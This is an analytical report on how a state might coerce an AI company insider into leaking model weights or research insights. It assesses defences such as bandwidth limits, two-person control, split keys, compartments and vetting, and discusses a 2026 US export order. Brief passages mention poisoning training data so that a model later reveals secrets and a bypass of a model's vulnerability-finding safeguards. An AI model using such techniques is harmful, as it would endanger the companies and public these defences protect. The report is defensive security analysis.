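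A thief using the whole connection would need 93 days to make a perfect copy. Using only a tenth of it, to hide among normal traffic, would take about two and a half years. But RAND warned that a thief may not need a perfect copy. Models often still work well with each weight stored in only four bits, and a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The following times assume a one-terabyte model that stores each weight in 16 bits.

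| What the thief takes | At one megabit per second | At 5% of the full size a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 1 TB | 93 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy, 250 GB | 23 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy, 62.5 GB | 6 days | 15 months |

The last column uses the example limit for RAND's level 4, which works out at about 13 kilobits per second, slower than an old dial-up modem. The one-megabit limit is nearly 80 times faster and would let almost four terabytes out in a year. That limit would give the security team time to notice a theft but would not prevent one that nobody noticed. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit low enough to stop undetected thefts too, but they haven't set a figure because the right one depends on the size of the model.

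A company can also limit how much data each person can output. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggested a quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, Mira would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but if the coercer controlled 50 researchers, they could take it in 20 months.

RAND's experts had a heated debate about bandwidth limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. Both could be right about different kinds of work, since reading a model's answers takes very little bandwidth and training one model across several buildings takes a great deal.

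### What the companies have said

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each described some protections for model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic said that two people had to authorize access to the weights and that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. These measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than states. Anthropic's safety policy at the time did not require them to stop a state that specifically targeted the company by compromising an insider, as Mira's coercer is doing.

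OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding sensitive research weights. It also said that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended a RAND security level for each of several dangerous capabilities, but this does not show what security Google had installed.

All these statements are older than the 2026 draft, so they can't show what the companies have in place now. They also leave out details that matter for coercion, such as how many people can approve a copy and who can change the list of approvers. The companies have good reason not to publish everything, but an outside inspector could check these points confidentially.

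Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Neither company has to follow it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, expect security to be uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves. They think a law with inspections and penalties would achieve the most security but cost the industry the most.

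### Ways around the second person

An administrator may be able to avoid the second person by adding an account he controls to the list of approvers, turning off the check during an outage, or copying a backup that the approval system doesn't cover. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass approvals for security code, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. At level 4, it also recommends holding changes to the code around the weights for at least 24 hours, so that other people can block a malicious one. A company should require the same approvals for changing the approval rules as for copying the weights.

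Split keys make this attack harder, because an administrator can't create a missing share by editing a list. But the custodians have to combine their shares on some machine, and anyone who controls that machine could copy the rebuilt key. The company should therefore combine them only inside tamper-resistant hardware that runs approved code and does not release the key.

Senior staff can also weaken the rules. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies its secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this provides meaningful assurance as an open question. A coercer who controlled that officer could get a badly built room approved, so an outside inspection would be worthwhile.

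A second person adds little protection if they approve everything. Suppose a coerced researcher makes an improper request, and there is a 10 percent chance that the coercer also controls the custodian who reviews it. If an uncoerced custodian always catches improper requests, the request succeeds 10 percent of the time. If he approves half of them because he is busy and trusts the researcher, it succeeds 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent, of the time. The company would then gain more from making custodians pay attention than from making them impossible to coerce.

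Split keys can also fail when every custodian is honest, because all three might provide their shares for what looks like ordinary maintenance. A company could test this by occasionally submitting improper requests and counting how many the custodians reject. It should also keep legitimate requests rare enough for custodians to read each one, and ask them to confirm the reason with someone other than the requester.

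The speed limit on cables does not cover drives that people carry out of the building. Under the draft, any transfer too large for an enclave's connection must travel on an encrypted drive. A coerced courier could hand over the drive, but it would be useless without the key, which should never travel with it. Two people should carry the drive, and different people should unlock it at the other end.

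RAND was stricter about most data leaving a level 5 network. It wanted each storage device to hold at most 1% of the full weights, so a company with a one-terabyte model would use devices of no more than 10 gigabytes. It also wanted no more than 50 gigabytes to leave in a month by all routes combined, except for copies of the weights in sealed devices. The 2026 draft allows several enclaves in different buildings, which requires larger transfers. One idea in it is to train a model across these buildings by carrying updates between them every day. Handling the drives would then become routine, and custodians might stop checking them carefully.

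### Sabotage and research speed

A limit on outgoing data doesn't help if the coercer wants Mira to damage the model. The draft does cover sabotage through data from outside the company, which must stay in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it. People review the data that the screening flags, but a company may choose to review only a sample. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that existing detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

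If Mira, as an insider, hid a flaw in code for the enclave, testers would have a chance to find it before the company signed the code. On the wider research network, some experimental code can run in confined environments without full human review. She could falsify results there and mislead her colleagues about which methods work. A company could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat the experiments that determine how it trains its next model.

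Splitting a key also creates a new opportunity for sabotage. If unlocking the weights takes three of five custodians, any three can block access by refusing, and with no backup the company could lose access to its own model. A coercer who wanted to slow the company down might prefer this to theft.

Companies may hesitate mainly because two-person control would slow research. Mira could no longer try an idea on the weights, look at the result and immediately try another, because each new piece of code would need testing and a signature. RAND pointed out that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

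Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save time and bandwidth, such as having a powerful model in an enclave plan an experiment and less capable models outside carry it out. They also want companies to be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, so that researchers can work more freely until then. This compromise is sensible only if the company builds the rooms and orders the chips years earlier. It also leaves the weights less protected before the switch, and a coercer could act during that time.

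### Vetting the custodians

The draft also relies on vetting that increases with access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. The company rescreens staff at the lowest level every 18 months and custodians every 13 months. It interviews people at the top two levels and their references. Staff from the third level up must report foreign contacts, and those from the fourth level up must also give notice of travel.

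Thiergart and colleagues require two people partly because they consider private vetting inherently limited. They leave open whether such vetting can be good enough against the most capable states, and suggest that companies may need help from the government. Mitch and colleagues likewise propose giving AI developers more access to official vetting programs. But the US government grants full security clearances almost exclusively to citizens. If custodians came to need a full clearance, a company would exclude most foreign researchers from the role even without a nationality rule of its own.

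The draft doesn't require custodians to be US citizens. It doesn't settle how companies should screen non-citizens and staff in offices abroad, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring it recommends. A company that wants to keep the role open to all nationalities should judge candidates individually and treat an honest report about relatives abroad as a reason to offer help.

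Custodians will need that help more than most employees, because their role makes them more likely to be threatened. RAND's level 5 includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material, partly to make extortion less likely. Mira's parents would need protection too, so any help bringing them to the United States should come before she accepts the role.

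## Cash limits, ransom bans and whether advertised inability deters

Two-person control might protect Mira's parents as well as the weights. If the officers in her home country knew that she couldn't copy a model, they would have less reason to visit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the ability to comply can be a disadvantage for someone facing a threat. A person who expects extortion could have his assets legally impounded, or break the hand he signs checks with. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates gain little by threatening people who dare not pay, though the law looks cruel to the victims.

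Under a secret ballot, a voter can still obey a threat, but she can't prove that she did, so nobody can make her punishment depend on how she voted.

Schelling stressed that such a commitment works only if the other side can see and understand it. The coercer also has to know about it early enough, because Mira's parents gain little if he arrests them before learning that she can't deliver.

### Shops that limited their cash

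The state betting agency in Victoria, Australia, tried something similar in about 400 of its roughly 430 shops, leaving out country shops where the risk was very low. In late 1980 it gave staff time-locked cash boxes, and a year later it limited the cash at each selling position to A$500. In late 1987 it put time locks on the main safes. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures. *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (Clarke and McGrath, 1990) used police records to compare armed robberies of the shops with those of other businesses.

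| Year | Betting shops | Banks | All commercial premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 |

In the year after the cash boxes arrived, robberies of betting shops fell by 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for all commercial premises, and they stayed low while bank robberies rose sharply. This is encouraging, but the agency left no comparable group of shops without the measures, and nobody tested the notices separately. The cash limit also reduced what a robber could take, so robbers may have stayed away because they expected a small haul.

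Signs alone may do little to deter robbers. Clarke and McGrath cite a 1988 study of Florida convenience stores that found robbers were no less likely to choose stores with signs about limited cash and locked safes. But robberies of bus drivers almost disappeared in New York and 18 other American cities after bus companies installed safes and charged flat fares.

The best-designed test took place in 120 convenience stores in Southern California. Crow and Bull (1975), in *Robbery Deterrence*, divided the stores into two matched groups of 60 and tossed a coin to choose which group to treat. Former armed robbers helped design the treatment, which included training for clerks, clearer windows and four new signs, one of which read "Clerk cannot open this safe". Over eight months, the treated stores had 40 robberies and the untreated stores had 57.

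Crow and Bull put the probability of this result arising by chance at 2 percent, but that is the chance of exactly 57 of the 97 robberies happening in untreated stores. The chance of 57 or more is about 5 percent, or 10 percent if equally large gaps in the other direction also count. Both figures assume that robberies are independent, although one store had five. In *Robbery Deterrence*, their 1980 review of the experiment, Motoyama, Rubenstein and Hartjens accepted only that the treatment had helped stores that had often been robbed before.

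The experiment doesn't show whether the safe sign contributed. Robbers took about as much per robbery from treated stores as from the others, and Crow and Bull wrote that the effect of reduced cash on robbery was "not known". Before the trial, teams that included former robbers had rated the stores as targets. These ratings were almost unrelated to whether a store had a sign saying that staff couldn't open the safe (a correlation of 0.08), while their correlation with difficulty of escape was 0.66.

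### Italy's freeze on family assets

Italy tried to make the families of kidnap victims unable to pay. Law 82 of March 15, 1991, allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of a victim and the victim's immediate family. Kidnappings for ransom almost disappeared in the mid-1990s, but most of the fall came before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 511 kidnappings in Italy from 1974 to 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 in the following ten years, about ten a year. They treat the freeze as only part of the explanation, along with electoral politics, the behavior of the police and the attractions of the drug trade.

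Even under a freeze, relatives with hidden money or generous friends may be able to pay. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reported that many families would have been more than willing to pay despite the law. Paying did not guarantee a victim's safety. Kidnappers had received a ransom for 47 of the 93 victims who had died in captivity since 1969.

Detotto (2015), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, concluded that limiting a family's ability to pay reduces kidnappings but may have unintended effects on deaths and the length of captivity. Detotto, Mccannon and Vannini (2014), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration*, examined all ransom kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 and found that deterrence policies had "mixed effects" on how long they lasted. Similarly, if officers have already detained Mira's parents when she says she can't copy the weights, the officers may keep holding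 them while she looks for a way.

### Governments that refuse to pay

Since 1973 the US government has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. This is a weaker test of Schelling's idea because a government that refuses to pay could still change its mind. In the RAND review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) says the policy might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it or care about it. A group that wants publicity gets it whether or not anyone pays. The database he used lists 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016, and he found no noticeable decline that he could attribute to the policy.

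The studies Jenkins compares disagree. Brandt, George and Sandler estimated in 2016 that when terrorists won concessions, they went on to carry out 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Their figures, for 2001 to 2013, imply that refusing to pay prevented some kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear relationship between whether a country paid ransoms and how often its people were kidnapped. Kidnappers had taken 225 Americans since 2001, more than any other nationality, and 143 people from France, which reportedly pays. But these totals don't account for how many Americans and French people were in dangerous places.

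The evidence is clearer on what happens to hostages after capture. According to New America, 81 percent of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33 percent of British and 25 percent of American hostages. Jenkins thinks jihadists' hostility to the United States explains part of the difference. Still, if a policy of refusing to pay fails to prevent a kidnapping, it may leave the hostage worse off.

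### The coercer's calculation

A coercer who cares only about the expected result will act when

p × V > C,

where *p* is the chance of delivery as he sees it, *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the cost of trying, including his officers' time and the risk of a scandal. Suppose the cost is 5. If the prize is worth 100, he will act only if he thinks the chance of delivery is above 5 percent. If it is worth 10,000, as the weights of a frontier model might be to a state, a chance above 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, is enough.

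Suppose Mira's company announces that no researcher acting alone can deliver the weights. If this is true, the coercer gains nothing by coercing her, but if it is false, he has a 20 percent chance of success. The table shows his expected gain, which he compares with the cost of 5.

| Chance he gives to the claim being false | Chance of delivery | Prize of 100 | Prize of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
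| 100% | 20% | 20: acts | 2,000: acts |
| 10% | 2% | 2: leaves her alone | 200: acts |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.2: leaves her alone | 20: acts |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.02: leaves her alone | 2: leaves her alone |

With the smaller prize, the claim protects Mira even if he has considerable doubts. With the larger one, it protects her only if he is more than 99.75 percent sure that it is true. The numbers are invented, but any very large prize has this effect, so advertised inability would probably work less well for model weights than the experience of betting shops suggests. By Clarke and McGrath's figures, robbers who ignored the notices between 1981 and 1986 got an average of about A$1,800 per robbery. An AI company's closest equivalent to the cash limit is a monthly quota on the data each researcher can take out, which makes any one delivery less valuable.

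Raising the coercer's cost would also help. Jenkins found that catching kidnappers and destroying their gangs reduced kidnapping more than anything else. But the people questioning Mira's parents are police officers, whom nobody in their town will arrest. To deter a coercer who is 90 percent sure of the company's claim, other governments would have to raise his cost from 5 to over 200. Sanctions on a few officials seem unlikely to do that.

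### How a company could make the claim credible

Schelling pointed out that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A man can have a reputable doctor confirm his health or a reputable auditor confirm his costs. An AI company could likewise have an outside inspector try to copy the weights using one employee's access, including an executive's. If the attempt failed, the inspector could publish a short statement that no single employee can copy the full weights or change the rules that prevent it. The statement would need a date and the names of the models it covers, but it could leave out how many custodians there are, who they are and how they approve a request.

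The inspector should repeat the test regularly, since a coercer could reasonably assume that an old result no longer holds. If a statement were missing, he would know that something had gone wrong, so the company should have time to fix a problem and pass a second test before the next statement is due.

The company must not advertise limits that aren't real. Crow and Bull warned shops against false signs because staff turnover was high and clerks would eventually tell a friendly customer the truth. A robber who had heard about one false sign might then beat a clerk who really couldn't open the safe. AI researchers also change jobs and talk to friends, and a false claim by one company could endanger the families of people at another. Secret exceptions are dangerous for the same reason. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, which gave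 later kidnappers a reason to doubt the official policy against such deals.

Anthropic and OpenAI only partly advertise inability in their public statements about multi-person approval, which leave open whether an executive could grant an exception. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, which a coercer could read, also did not require protection against a state that compromised an insider.

The statement also has to reach the officer in a provincial town, who is unlikely to read a security report. The company should therefore put a plain version on its recruitment page and encourage staff to mention it. Mira could tell her mother, long before anyone asks, that nobody at work can copy a model alone. If the police are listening, they will hear it too. Because the company tells everyone the same thing, her saying it would not suggest that she had reported a threat.

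### Where the pressure could go instead

A coercer who believes the statement can still demand something else. He could ask Mira what she remembers about training methods, or ask her to introduce him to a custodian. The company should limit its claim to the weights, because a broader claim would be false and could make him doubt the rest.

He could also coerce several people at once. Schelling noted that a commitment made to many people is harder to undo, because it is more difficult to bring all of them into the negotiation. If the key requires three custodians and each costs the coercer 5 to threaten, he must spend 15. For a prize of 10,000, he needs only a 0.15 percent chance of success to break even. If he thinks threatening all five custodians' families has a 10 percent chance of getting the key, he would spend 25 for an expected gain of 1,000. This is another reason to choose custodians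 whose relatives live under different governments.

The statement may put more pressure on senior staff. Schelling observed that a binding contract moves the bargaining to whoever can release a person from it. Something similar happened in Argentina in the 1970s. According to Jenkins, kidnappers switched from officials to corporate executives when the government took a hard line, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. At an AI company, a coercer would look for whoever can appoint custodians or order an emergency copy, so the approval rules should bind the chief executive too. Families of senior staff should be able to get help before the company publishes its statement.

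Finally, the coercer could try another company. Clarke and McGrath report some evidence that subway robberies rose slightly after New York buses introduced exact fares, and robbers in Australia told interviewers they would switch to easier targets. But Clarke found no sign that robbers in Victoria had moved between banks and other premises, and he thought people generally exaggerated this risk. The risk may be greater in AI because a state that wants frontier weights has only a few companies to choose from. If just one passes the inspection, the coercer can look up which employees of the others have parents in his country. The companies would protect their staff better by adopting the same rule and publishing their inspection results together. The coercer might then turn to hacking, which would still threaten the weights but give him less reason to send anyone to Mira's parents.

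## Research knowledge that access controls cannot protect

No inspector can certify that Mira is unable to describe how her company trained a model, even if the inspector can certify that no employee can copy the model's weights alone. The weights fill about a terabyte, while a training method may fit in a paragraph of 200 words, or about 1,200 characters, which is some 800 million times smaller. At the strict limit of 13 kilobits per second, sending the weights would take 20 years and sending the paragraph would take under a second. Mira could also say the paragraph aloud in less than a minute and a half. She wouldn't have to request access to any system, so there would be no request for a second person to refuse.

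One method of about that size is now public. Computers train models faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, but the usual 16-bit format rounds anything smaller than about 0.00000003 to zero, and training depends on many corrections smaller than that. Researchers can avoid this by multiplying the model's error by a large number, such as 1,024, before calculating the corrections, and dividing by the same number afterwards. A correction of 0.00000001 becomes about 0.00001 during the calculation, so it isn't rounded to zero. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extends RAND's earlier work on protecting weights, includes this method among its examples of algorithmic insights.

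### How RAND studied the problem

The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, another ten sent in their answers, and the team interviewed eight experts in more depth. The experts rated how feasible each attack method was for the five classes of attacker in that earlier work, from hobbyists to the most capable states. They also rated how well the defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find where a proposed security level was too weak or too strong.

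The result is a list of 44 methods of attack, 38 of them carried over from the work on weights. The six new ones show that knowledge leaks differently from weights. Three involve watching or listening, whether from outside the building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder. A fourth is poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets. The last two are former employees, who leave with the knowledge in their heads, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation. Extortion, including threats against family members, was among the 38 methods carried over.

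The experts worried most about attacks through people, and thought even a hobbyist could get something from a former employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the best insights are often compact, widely applicable and easy to pass on, which makes them both valuable and hard to secure. They found no strong link between how much an insight is worth and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

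These are judgments rather than counts of real leaks, and the study doesn't estimate how much harm any particular theft would do. The participants were mostly security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is a better guide to how secrets get out than to how much secrecy would slow research.

### Ideas, skill and failed experiments

What Mira knows about the 16-bit trick comes in three forms, and a coercer could not get all of them equally easily.

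A coerced researcher can explain an idea in one conversation. The coercer doesn't need to trust her, because his own engineers can test whether the idea works.

The skill needed to make the idea work is harder to hand over. Someone who has trained many large models may notice from a small fluctuation in a graph that a run is about to fail, without being able to explain how. The coercer could get some of this skill by having Mira answer his engineers' questions for months, but that would give her and her colleagues more chances to report him. He would get more of it by making her move home and work for him. Even if he lacked the staff and chips to use the idea, he could pass it to someone who had them.

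Knowing what failed can save a rival work, though this knowledge is easy to overlook because it seems worthless. Suppose a team tried 30 variations of a method and three worked. A rival who knew only those three would still have to test the other 27 to rule out something better. With the full list, the rival could skip them. The saving could be large. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that figure excluded all the earlier research and test runs. Outsiders can't work out the dead ends by studying the finished model, but a researcher who knows them could recite a list in a few minutes.

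Former Google engineer Linwei Ding stole thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. If Mira passed on research knowledge only in conversation, there would be no stolen pages to find.

### Splitting knowledge into compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartments, which are groups of people and files that share a secret and keep it from everyone else. In their example, a fictional Dr. Chen chooses training data. Another team has developed a method for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels, each meant to stop the same class of attacker as the matching level for model weights.

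| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a coercer could get from her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files, as any employee can | The whole recipe |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader for a summary | The summary |
| 3 | The team sends a summary without the techniques, and the company logs the transfer | The summary, with a record that she asked |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The summary, traceable to her |
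| 5 | An administrator passes on her question, and two people bring the answer on a drive | The summary, but no names of people on the other team |

Most of the benefit comes at level 2, which requires little more than a change of habit. Dr. Chen can't reveal a recipe she has never seen. But Mira works on training methods, so she would be on the team that developed the recipe, and a coercer could get it from her at any level.

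The company can go further by splitting the recipe. Suppose the recipe has four parts, 40 people work on it, and a state has a 2 percent chance of coercing each of them into telling everything they know.

| Who knows what | Chance of losing at least one part | Chance of losing the whole recipe |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 know everything | 55% | 55% |
| Four groups of ten, and nobody knows more than one part | 55% | 0.1% |
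| The same groups, but five of the 40 know everything | 55% | 10% |

These numbers are invented and again treat each person's chance as independent, but they show that splitting the recipe makes losing all of it much less likely. Splitting doesn't reduce the chance of losing a part, which may be valuable on its own. Nearly all the remaining risk to the whole recipe comes from the five people who know everything. A company should therefore ask which managers need the full recipe, and offer those who do the same help with relatives as the custodians of the weights.

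An AI assistant that can search all of a company's files may defeat access controls by showing an employee information she could not open herself. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the room hosted discussions about sensitive research, so the recorder was also a way around file permissions.

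At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend canary traps, slightly altered versions of a secret that show who leaked it. These might catch an engineer who sells secrets, but they are dangerous for Mira. A coercer who trains a model with an altered recipe and gets poor results may decide she lied and punish her parents. A company that uses them should choose alterations that don't affect how well the method works.

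The strictest levels also restrict how people live. Level 4 requires approval for travel to risky countries and a review of what staff publish. Level 5 bans remote work on insights, may require staff to live on site, and bars routine sharing with foreign nationals. A travel ban might keep Mira from being questioned in her parents' town, but she could still reveal the idea over the phone.

### How quickly a secret loses value

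Many secrets don't need protecting for long, because rivals discover them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, an insight that halves the computing power needed equals about eight months of average progress in methods.

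Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are one example. OpenAI closely guarded its first one, o1, before releasing it in late 2024. DeepSeek released a competitor in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on its models' output, so DeepSeek may not have discovered the method independently. Either way, secrecy inside OpenAI could not have protected the general idea once customers could see the product. Finer details of how a company trains such a model can stay hidden for much longer.

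We can adapt the coercer's calculation from the case of the weights to a secret that loses value over time. Suppose an insight is worth 100 to him on the day Mira's team discovers it, he has an 80 percent chance of getting a usable account from her, and he loses 5 by trying.

| Time for the insight's value to halve | Expected gain at once | After six months | After a year | No longer worth trying after |
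|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 | 20 | 5 | 1 year |
| 8 months | 80 | 48 | 28 | 2 years 8 months |
| 2 years | 80 | 67 | 57 | 8 years |

These numbers are invented too. They suggest that someone who has left the company or moved to unrelated work gradually becomes less worth threatening. Mira doesn't get this protection while she stays in her job, because she learns new secrets as the old ones lose their value. If a threat leads her to ask for other work, the company should agree and keep helping her for at least as long as her old knowledge is useful.

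A company could also publish methods that its rivals already have. It would lose little by doing so, and it would remove one reason to question people who know the methods.

### OpenAI's "information tenting"

OpenAI was using compartments before RAND's study came out. In July 2025 the Financial Times described "information tenting" at the company, under which employees could work only on projects they were specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, staff who knew about it could discuss it only with others who had been let in on the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company had also tightened staff vetting, and it sped up these changes after DeepSeek's release, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

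*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a November 2026 Reuters report published by The Indian Express, cites five people who said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could read the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository from there.

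OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the critical details of its models. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents, many of which it used to keep on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. In August 2026 the executive in charge of an internal security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI therefore still appears to use compartments for its most sensitive projects, while much of its other code remains widely readable. On RAND's scale, the compartments look like level 2 or 3 and the shared repository like level 1. No outsider has published a check of which work OpenAI puts in each.

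### What secrecy costs research

City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives no measurements. The complaint is plausible because researchers often solve problems with something they heard from another team. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the ban on working in more than one top-level compartment is particularly hard for AI research. Their experts agreed that strict measures would be costly and would improve security, but disagreed about whether the gain was worth the cost. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

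A rough calculation suggests that whether compartments are worthwhile depends on how often they would stop a theft and how much time each theft would save a rival. If compartments slowed a company's research by 10 percent, it would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a stolen insight would save a rival eight months, preventing one such theft every six or seven years would offset that loss. If the rival would have found the same method in two months anyway, the company would need to prevent a theft every 20 months. This favors strict compartments for a few insights that rivals are unlikely to rediscover soon, and normal conversation about the rest.

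### What secrecy costs safety work

Safety researchers need to discuss the secrets that companies guard most closely. In 2026, some researchers worried about new designs for models that would reason without leaving a record people can read, and wanted companies to agree not to build them. Such an agreement is hard to reach if nobody may tell another company or an outside expert what designs their own company is considering.

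Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into a leak about its model designs. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says the company suspected them of passing information to an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and the outside researcher denies being the source of the leak. OpenAI said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public can't tell from these accounts who is right.

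Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his request for clear rules on how staff may talk to outside auditors is sensible whoever is right about the firings. A company could name the outsiders with whom staff may discuss a topic, provide an approved channel, and specify in writing what must stay secret. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a proposal on model designs with the outside researcher, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. His account suggests that staff can have some useful discussions with outsiders without revealing secrets.

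Companies also limit what outside evaluators learn. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's, but excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from its own pilot with outside evaluators. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluations. A state could coerce evaluators as well as employees, so both should get the same briefings and help.

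The investigation at OpenAI could also discourage people from reporting threats. Security officers asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. If Mira's evidence of a threat is a conversation with her mother on her phone, she may hesitate to show it to the same team. OpenAI said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but someone who reveals a secret to protect her parents does so deliberately, and she can't tell from that statement whether the company would forgive her.

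### What a coercer can still get

Even at a company that compartmentalizes its research and protects its model weights well, a coercer could make Mira tell him the main ideas behind her work, what her team tried without success, and roughly what it plans to do next. He could also ask her to explain what his engineers didn't understand. He would probably not get the whole recipe from her if the company had split it, and he would not acquire all of her skill. But he could get a useful part of what she knows in an evening, and her employer might never find out.

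The company can replace a stolen password or issue new shares of a key, but it can't make the coercer forget an idea. A report is therefore most useful before Mira has told him anything. If she reports afterwards, the company can still work out what he knows, stop relying on that secret for its lead, and look for others who have been asked the same questions. It can do none of this if she stays silent, because no system alerts it when someone answers a question.

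The measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add to protect insights include a way for staff to report security concerns without reprisal and, at level 4, a duty to disclose relationships that could expose them to coercion. None of these measures offers help to someone who discloses such a relationship or reports that police have questioned her parents. This gap matters more for what Mira knows than for weights, because weights have several other defenses, while her knowledge is protected mainly by her willingness to speak up. A company that spends millions on compartments should also pay for the lawyer, leave and family support that would make it safer for her to do so.

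## The June 2026 export order and whether nationality-neutral defenses suffice

If a company can't stop people from repeating what they know, it could try to keep some nationalities from learning it. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using one of the company's models, and for most of that time it also barred them from using a second. The government's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, not coerced employees.

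On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a license to give any "foreign person" access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its most advanced models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality, so it turned both models off for all of them. Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security that Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

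Officials had heard of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Nobody in the published accounts alleges that an employee leaked anything.

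On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. His second letter did not extend this to Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Khawam and Schnabel warn that it could impose such controls on any company's next model. They also cite a report that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea when the industry objected.

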